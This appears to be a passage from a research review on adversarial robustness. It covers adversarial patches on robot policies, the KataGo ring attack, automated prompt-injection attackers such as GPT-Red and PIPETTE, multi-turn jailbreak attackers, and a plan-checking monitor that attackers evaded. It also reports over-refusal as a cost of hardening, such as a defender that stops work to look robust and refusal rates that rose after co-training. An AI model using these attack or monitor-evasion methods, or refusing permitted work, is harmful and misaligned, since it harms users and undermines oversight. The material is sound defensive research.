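### Defences that do more harm than the attack

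*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared simpler filters that need no training, using 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The agents either landed a simulated spacecraft or drove on a simulated motorway. The score is the average return across several attack budgets divided by the average return without an attack, so 1 means no loss.

Averaging the last three observations gave the clearest benefit, raising a SAC lander's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75. On the motorway, PGD had no effect on the undefended SAC agent, which scored 1.00, but the same averaging cut its score to 0.53. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones cut it to 0.17. With a DQN lander, the detector lowered the score under PGD from 0.85 to -2.02. The score is negative because crashes in this task earn negative returns.

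High scores in this benchmark are harder to interpret. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence, including filters that badly distorted the other agents' observations. It probably takes the same action whatever it observes. The benchmark also has no learned attackers, and it computes each attack without accounting for the filter applied afterwards. So although Mohan and colleagues show which filters damage an agent, the gain from averaging observations might disappear against an attacker who plans for it.

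## Robot policies built on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can do many tasks, whereas the simulated robots in the earlier tests each learned only one. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the bread on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a large model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, outputs each movement as a short series of tokens. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs eight movements at once, called a chunk. Another model, π0, produces chunks by gradually turning random noise into movements. Most tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks take the most steps.

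### How one wrong movement leads to others

One wrong movement can lead a robot to see images unlike any in training, as can happen when a driving policy steers off its usual path. VLAs are especially vulnerable to this because their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake.

In tests reported in *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), random errors of 2.5% of the permitted range in π0's movements cut its success rate from 96% to 52.4%, and errors of 5% cut it to zero. The paper explains VLAs' low tolerance for such errors by how much longer a policy stays off course when it can't recover from a mistake. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it always recovered after one step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

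### Recovery after an adversarial patch disappears

An attacker can rarely change every pixel that a robot's camera records, but may be able to put a printed patch in view, which can change a small part of the image by any amount. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed a patch attack called EDPA that needs only the weights of the model's encoders. It searches for a patch that changes the image encoder's output as much as possible and disturbs the match between the image and the instruction. A patch covering 5% of the image reduced OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO from 75% to zero.

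Earlier studies had shown that robots recover less often after longer disturbances. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether an optimised patch does more lasting harm than its duration explains. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA, removed the patch after a set number of chunks, and let the unchanged policy continue with clean images. They started counting once the patch had, for two chunks in a row, changed the policy's actions more than a random patch usually does.

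They compared the attack with four other conditions, giving the policy the same number of remaining steps in each:

- no disturbance;
- a random patch of the same size in the same place, to measure the effect of blocking the view;
- action errors as large as those the attack caused, in a new random direction at every chunk;
- action errors of the same size in one random direction throughout the episode.

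The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot still completed the task. Without a disturbance, it was 100% throughout.

| Tasks and chunks since onset | EDPA patch | Errors in a fixed direction | Errors in changing directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Long, 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| Long, 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
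| Long, 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| Goal, 0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Goal, 5 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Five chunks last only two seconds. On the Long tasks, two seconds of errors in a fixed direction reduced recovery by 13 percentage points, while the EDPA patch reduced it by 64. Wu and colleagues attribute the 51-point difference (95% confidence interval 38 to 62) to the attack itself. The difference was positive on all ten Long tasks and on nine of the ten Goal tasks.

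Wu and colleagues conclude that neither the blocked view, the size of the errors, nor their steady direction alone explains the harm, but they do not identify what does. The patch may steadily push the arm in a particularly harmful direction, which a randomly chosen direction would seldom match. The patch's errors mostly pointed the same way from one chunk to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 on the Long tasks. A control using the attack's usual direction from other episodes could test this explanation.

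The damage may have been reversible, since no object left the workspace and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps. A longer time limit might therefore raise the recovery rates.

This kind of experiment requires restarting the simulator from exactly the same state. LIBERO's standard snapshots left out the gripper's internal command and some of the variables used to place and draw objects, so a resumed run could differ from the original even without an attack. Wu and colleagues added the missing data and checked that replayed runs produced identical actions.

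The older OpenVLA model gave a similar result. After five chunks, it recovered in 3% of episodes with the EDPA patch and 42% with a random patch. This comparison covered only 33 episodes and did not include the two controls that matched the size of the action errors.

### Correcting the robot while the patch is still there

Wu and colleagues also trained the policy to act correctly with the patch in view. They collected states in which the original policy would succeed if the patch disappeared but fail if it stayed. They then added a small set of trainable weights and taught the policy to choose the same action from the patched image as the original policy chose from the clean one.

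When the retrained policy took over one chunk after the attack began to work, success on the Long tasks rose from 7.7% to 47.4%. When it took over after five chunks, success reached 20.5%. On the Goal tasks, taking over after five chunks instead of one reduced success from 88.1% to 39.3%. Success without an attack stayed about the same.

The simpler method of pasting patches onto ordinary demonstration images worked about as well, and gave 48.7% after one chunk and 21.8% after five on the Long tasks. So there is no clear evidence that training on the states an attack produces adds anything to training on the patches themselves. The tests used new patches, but Wu and colleagues do not describe optimising them against the retrained policies, so the attacker was probably not adaptive.

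### Worst-case training on inputs and actions

RobustVLA, the method of Guo and colleagues, adds two worst-case terms to a VLA's ordinary training loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\Big[L(o,A)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le 0.03}L(o,A+\delta)+\max_{\omega}L\big(\omega(o),A\big)\Big]$$

Here $o$ is what the model observes and $A$ is the demonstrated movement. For the middle term, three steps of PGD find a change $\delta$ to the demonstrated movement that the model fits badly. The last term alters the input but keeps the target movement the same. The program chooses the type of change $\omega$ by how much each type has recently raised the loss, with a bonus for types it has rarely tried. It then adds a worst-case pixel perturbation of up to 8/255, also found with three PGD steps.

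This raised π0's average success rate across 17 kinds of disturbance from 62.6% to 76.6%. Most of the gain came from disturbed images. For example, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% when a tenth of the pixels were corrupted. Average success under five kinds of action error rose only from 44.5% to 53.3%, likely because the method trains on fixed recordings. It changes the target movement but not the next recorded image, so the training data never shows where a wrong movement would have taken the arm.

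Guo and colleagues trained with PGD but tested the hardened model on preset disturbances, such as random noise, rotated images and reworded instructions. They did not optimise any of these disturbances against the model. The results therefore show better tolerance of faults and noise, but not resistance to an adaptive attacker.

### Retraining only the image encoder

Xu and colleagues left the rest of OpenVLA unchanged and retrained its image encoder $E$ to stay close to the original encoder $E_0$:

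$$\min_E\;\tfrac12\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+\tfrac12\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

where $v$ is a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second teaches the encoder to ignore the patch. Training uses every intermediate patch that EDPA produces and restarts the patch from random pixels every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder does not adapt to just one. Like a smoothness regulariser, this limits how much the model's response can change, but it acts on the encoder's output instead of the action.

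Average success under EDPA rose from 0% to 34.2%. Under UADA, an older attack that directly targets OpenVLA's actions, it rose from 2.6% to 21.7%. The benefit was much smaller on harder tasks. Under UADA, success reached 41.2% on the Object tasks but only 2.6% on the Long tasks. A modest improvement on each image may not be enough when the robot has to act correctly for longer.

Xu and colleagues do not say whether they generated new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused patches made for the original one, an adaptive attacker could probably do more damage.

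### Training on disturbances first and clean data second

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue that training on clean and disturbed inputs together creates a conflict, because the model has to respond to fine details in clean inputs but not in disturbed ones. Their method separates the two by training the model first on increasingly corrupted instructions, then on increasingly corrupted images, and finally on clean data alone.

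The evidence for a conflict is weak. On the original OpenVLA, the gradients for clean inputs and corrupted instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.09, so the two goals were almost unrelated. A conflict would give a negative value. Staged training did better than mixed training on disturbed instructions, but success on familiar image disturbances was nearly the same, at 51.3% and 51.1%.

The table shows success rates in per cent before and after each kind of hardening. The tests differ, so the gains cannot be used to rank the methods.

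| Method and model | Test | Before | After | Attacker adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA, π0 | Clean | 96.0 | 95.5 | – |
| RobustVLA, π0 | 17 preset disturbances | 62.6 | 76.6 | No |
| RobustVLA, OpenVLA | 17 preset disturbances | 34.4 | 47.6 | No |
| Encoder retraining, OpenVLA | Clean | 74.7 | 73.3 | – |
| Encoder retraining, OpenVLA | EDPA patches | 0.0 | 34.2 | Not stated |
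| Encoder retraining, OpenVLA | UADA patches | 2.6 | 21.7 | Not stated |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA | Clean | 70.3 | 69.3 | – |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA | Instruction disturbances seen in training | 47.1 | 68.1 | No |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA | Image disturbances seen in training | 47.0 | 51.3 | No |
| STRONG-VLA, OpenVLA | New image disturbances | 68.6 | 68.6 | No |

All three methods reduce ordinary performance only slightly. STRONG-VLA helped most against corrupted instructions and did not help with new kinds of image disturbance. Xie and colleagues also compare it with RobustVLA. On OpenVLA, STRONG-VLA did better when the colours changed (69.3% against 38.1%) but failed under strong random noise (1.0% against 60.9%). Xie and colleagues probably did not rerun RobustVLA, because their figures for it are identical to those Guo and colleagues had published.

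Wang, Xu and Li (2026) did test a more recent defence against adaptive attackers in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They noticed that patches often make the image encoder respond as if a second robot arm were in view, or hide the real one. Their detector uses the robot's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, and compares this with where the encoder's features place it. If the two disagree, it masks the suspicious parts of the image. The model needs no retraining.

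Wang and colleagues tried one attack that preserved the features of the real arm and another that minimised the detector's score. Both evasions made the attack less effective. This is encouraging, but a stronger attacker might find a better balance between avoiding detection and causing harm. Detection also has to be fast, because the robots in Wu and colleagues' tests quickly became unable to recover.

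### Does a reasoning step dampen an attack?

Some VLAs reason before they act, which might let them correct for a misleading image. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) compared three models in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*. OpenVLA-OFT has no reasoning step, DeepThinkVLA writes out a plan, and RD-VLA passes its internal state through the same layers 12 times. The table gives their success rates on LIBERO in per cent.

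| Model | Clean | Random image noise | Ten-step PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

It is unclear whether DeepThinkVLA does better because of its written plan. When Trinh and colleagues switched the plan off, success under random noise changed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. They did not report the same comparison under PGD.

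Trinh and colleagues found that an attack on RD-VLA had almost the same effect with 12 passes as with 8, at a ratio of 1.005. This suggests that RD-VLA's fragility doesn't come from each pass multiplying the error. Under random noise, its actions changed 8.2 times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. Error growth of 19.2% per pass would explain that difference over 12 passes, because $1.192^{12}\approx 8.2$, but at that rate, going from 8 passes to 12 would have doubled the attack's effect.

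We would expect this if the loop quickly settles into a stable state and a perturbed image simply shifts that state, much as the error levelled off in the one-number model with $w = 0.9$. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the amplification comes from the image encoder and the state the loop settles into. However, the attack reduced success to zero at every depth, so the actions may already have changed as much as they could. Testing a weaker attack would help check this.

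The experiment also tests only one model of each type, and RD-VLA has 0.5 billion parameters compared with about 7 billion for OpenVLA-OFT. The result shows that reasoning does not guarantee robustness, but it does not establish that this kind of reasoning generally makes a model fragile.

A written plan might still help a monitor detect attacks. Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the plan against the instruction. It flagged 98.9% of episodes in which an attacker had swapped the object named in the plan. When the attacker also inserted the correct name elsewhere, it flagged only 5.5%, about the same as its false-alarm rate, although the attack did just as much harm.

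They also combined this check with a detector of unusual actions and found that it never raised success under attack. This was inevitable because they counted every flagged episode as a failure. A fairer test would let the robot respond to an alarm, for example by pausing or switching to a safer policy.

### Agents that plan with a learned world model

A world model predicts how the environment will change after each action, so an agent can try out actions in its own simulation before it takes them. Agents in the Dreamer family do this with a recurrent hidden state that they update from each new image. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four of these agents on 20 simulated control tasks.

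The attacks had five goals: to change the agent's actions, make them more random, lower its estimate of future reward, shift its hidden state, or make that state differ from the world model's prediction. Lowering the reward estimate was the most damaging in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making actions more random was the most damaging in 28. The two attacks on the hidden state and the predictions were each the most damaging in only four. Testing only the attack that changes the agent's actions would therefore have missed the strongest of the five in most combinations.

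The timing of attacks also affected performance. Zhang and colleagues score performance over a range of attack budgets, with 1 as the highest possible return. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent overall, averaged 0.52 across the five attacks when they altered every frame. It scored 0.71 when they altered only the first half of the episode and 0.78 when they altered only the second. It scored 0.74 when they altered every other frame and 0.93 when they altered every fourth, so a few clean frames in a row were usually enough for the agent to recover.

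Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But an early attack also leaves the robot in a worse position, as in the patch experiments, and with more time to lose reward. Resetting the agent's memory when the attack stops, while leaving the robot where it is, would help separate these effects.

The benchmark tested filtering the agent's input images as a defence but did not test adversarial training. JPEG compression and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored them. They recovered much less when the attacker computed gradients through the filter. Filtering helped least in a pole-balancing task, perhaps because it blurred the thin pole.

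## Go programs and language-model agents retrained against new attackers

In most of the earlier tests, an attacker altered a model's inputs within a perturbation budget. An opponent in the board game Go plays only legal moves, and the program sees the true board. An attacker can mislead a language-model agent by writing a web page or an email that the agent will read. A small ε can't describe these attacks because one stone or one sentence can change the whole situation, so smoothness regularisers and certificates don't directly apply.

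In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead measure robustness by the computing power needed to train an opponent that beats the program, as a percentage of the computing power used to train the program. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so training an opponent that good never needs more than 100%. They also ask whether the program makes losing mistakes that a person would avoid, and how much it helps to give the program more time per move.

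### The ring attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in "visits" per move, and KataGo's late-2023 network was already superhuman with 64.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. It practised against weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones. Although it loses to amateurs, it eventually won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits.

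The attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the opponent captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, a defence that a novice can learn easily.

Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable case for defence because the program plays far better than people on average, the attacker has few legal moves, and there was a known weakness to fix. Playing well against an attacker is also part of playing Go well, so making the program robust should not inherently weaken its ordinary play.

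### Three defences and their new opponents

KataGo's developer tried the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from hand-made positions containing rings, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The December 2023 network trained this way never lost to the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. One used a different ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating board positions stops it from recovering. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Another attacker, which built larger, oblong rings, still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

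The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, similar to the alternating training used for simulated robots. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against. The ninth attacker still beat the final defender in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

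Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker without using any of the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so repeated retraining did make the program harder to beat when it could search longer.

The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo uses convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring points, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it, and 78% after further training.

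In the table, compute is the attacker's total training cost as a percentage of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins (%) | Compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
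| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The percentage for the nine-round defender understates the attacker's relative compute, because 21,681 of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days went into the original KataGo network. The arms race added about 6,600, so the fresh attacker's 1,401 GPU-days were about a fifth of the compute used for the defence itself. The 467% for the transformer overstates the attacker's relative compute, because most of it comes from training the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

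Repeated retraining against new attackers also weakened the program's ordinary play, although robustness and strength may not inherently conflict in Go. The final defender lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

Nearly all the reliable attacks used versions of the same ring. People see little difference between these versions, and an expert could carry out several of the attacks by hand, but training the networks against one kind of ring did not transfer well to the next. The transformer result makes convolutions an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face attacks on its blind spots. They don't rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would help.

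*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On a set of preset ring positions, this network was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable even to those positions.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, which was the main obstacle to a longer arms race. Tseng and colleagues proposed that one way forward was to use more varied attackers that need less computing power. Researchers working on language models have since tried to build such attackers.

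### How GPT-Red trains

Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material that an agent processes, such as a web page, an email or a file. Language models cannot reliably tell these instructions from the user's. Once the hostile text is in the agent's context, it can influence every later step, much as an early input does through a recurrent network's hidden state. Refusing to continue is a poor defence, because the agent usually needs the rest of the material to do its job.

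Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender model and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. It also picks the one place that the attacker may alter, for example a single search result.
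2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the attack.
3. Automatic checks give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules.
4. The program inserts the final version, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task.
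6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are not exact opposites. If the defender stops working as soon as anything looks suspicious, the attack fails, but the defender also earns nothing. This discourages the defender from stopping work, which is the easiest way to appear robust without being robust.

In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained alongside a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

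OpenAI did not include GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect, in this contest. According to its announcement, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for previous models, so the arms race proceeds slowly, from one release to the next.

### GPT-5.6 on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

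GPT-5.6 did best against the kind of attack it had trained on. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are messages an attacker writes to override higher-priority instructions. It resisted 95.9% of attacks in one class that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They held back whole datasets and every task in which the agent works on software for testing too. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Errors in the automatic grading account for some of the failures, but robustness clearly varies widely with the test.

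In another test, GPT-Red searched for attacks on the finished GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, which differed from those in its training. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The test was demanding, since GPT-Red had broken GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, but those attacks targeted older models.

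A low failure rate per attempt can still matter when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each of 1,000 injections had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 39%.

GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses, but its own weights stayed fixed. Wallace and colleagues do not report training an attacker against GPT-5.6 after its defences were complete. In Go, attackers trained at that stage exposed weaknesses in defended programs that had learned to beat the earlier attackers. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that automated attacks on the model will continue during deployment and that the company will reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden help.

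OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested the model for needless refusals, but it publishes no refusal rates. The claim is plausible given how the reward works, though the size of any harm to normal use is unknown.

### Why a more successful attacker can teach less

An attacker that succeeds more often does not necessarily provide better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, however, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks.

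PISmith's data produced the less robust model in three of four comparisons. The test had only 40 tasks, so the result above is a difference of eight tasks, and the other three comparisons differ by one or two. These results are enough to doubt that more successes always help, but not to conclude that they usually hurt.

He and colleagues' explanation is that both attackers kept rewording a few strategies. Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward for strategies it has not used before:

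$$r = \text{success}\times(1-E)$$

Success is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $E$ measures how well a list of known strategies explains the attack, from 0 to 1. A successful attack with $E = 0.9$ receives a reward of 0.1, while one with $E = 0.2$ receives 0.8. The training program regularly adds new strategies to the list and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't increase its reward by returning to an earlier trick. A language model assigns the scores used to compute $E$, and He and colleagues have not checked them against human judgements.

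Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the most robust model in all four comparisons. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the strongest attack succeeded on 20% of tasks for Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks than the other two methods, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

### Keeping the agent useful

Llama-8B, another small model, completed 40% of clean tasks, which contain no attack, before adversarial training. Training it to imitate correct behaviour on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced this to 15%, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 30%.

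One problem with reinforcement learning is that an agent gets the same zero for obeying an injection as for ignoring it and then giving up on the task. PIPETTE's defender training, PIPETTE-Blue, adds feedback on each token. It calculates how likely the model would be to produce that token if told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{p(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore})}{p(\text{token}\mid\text{told to obey})}$$

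If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The reward is therefore positive for tokens that fit the user's task and negative for tokens that fit the injection, even within the same response. The training also teaches the agent to check whether new material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

He and colleagues tested the finished models with two automated searches, TAP and Genetic, which revise an attack up to about 250 times for each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each search succeeded, then the percentage of clean tasks each model completed. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training-based defences.

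| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

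PIPETTE kept almost all of each model's usefulness on clean tasks. Qwen3.6-27B lost more under attack, completing 87.5% of the users' tasks with PIPETTE during the TAP search, compared with 97.5% without a defence. Filters that discard suspicious material can reduce usefulness much more. Under one preset attack on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard let through 0.24% of attacks, but the agent finished 16% of its tasks. With PIPETTE, 1.43% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 58% of its tasks.

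The searches adapted to the finished models, but a small, 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, and its instructions did not mention PIPETTE. He and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the hardened agents, and they suggest that one might succeed too rarely to learn anything. Starting with easier opponents solved this problem for Go attackers. An attacker trained against a hardened agent could likewise start with partly hardened versions of it.

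### From single messages to conversations

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, studied jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the model should refuse. They first trained attackers to send a single message, then trained the same attackers to hold conversations of up to five turns, reading each reply before writing the next message. The opponent in both stages was a frozen copy of GPT-4.1.

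The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark for which the attack succeeded. It also includes SEMA, an earlier method that writes all its messages in advance. All three attackers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

| Target | Single message | SEMA, planned conversation | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.5 | 71.5 | 82.0 |
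| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.5 | 75.5 | 86.0 |

Attacks were clearly stronger over a conversation than in a single message, including against the three models not used in the attacker's training. Some of the gain may come from having up to five chances and from the additional training. Adapting to replies probably helps too, because the adaptive attacker beat SEMA on every target here. However, SEMA did better on three of the four targets on AdvBench, which supplied the training requests.

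In co-training, the attacker and defender take turns learning, switching every ten steps. The defender earns rewards for safe responses to attacks and helpful answers to harmless requests. The attacker needs a head start, since otherwise the defender easily blocks its weak attacks and both sides learn little. Bullwinkel and colleagues report only defenders trained against single-message attackers.

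The next table shows how co-training affected Qwen2.5-7B. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, and the last two give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Attacker in co-training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
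| 7 billion parameters | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

Training against the larger attacker made the defender safer, but it also raised the refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 0.8% to 11.2%. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed, so capability tests alone would not have revealed the extra refusals.

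These benchmarks consist of fixed prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report trying their conversational attackers on the co-trained defenders, or training any new attacker against them. A defender trained only on single messages may have learned little about requests that build up over several turns, which are the more important case given the attack results.

The attackers also became repetitive during co-training, which may be why the defender improved least on DAN, a set of jailbreaks in a different style. Two methods for making the attackers' wording less predictable did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested rewarding new strategies instead, as PIPETTE did five months later for prompt injection.
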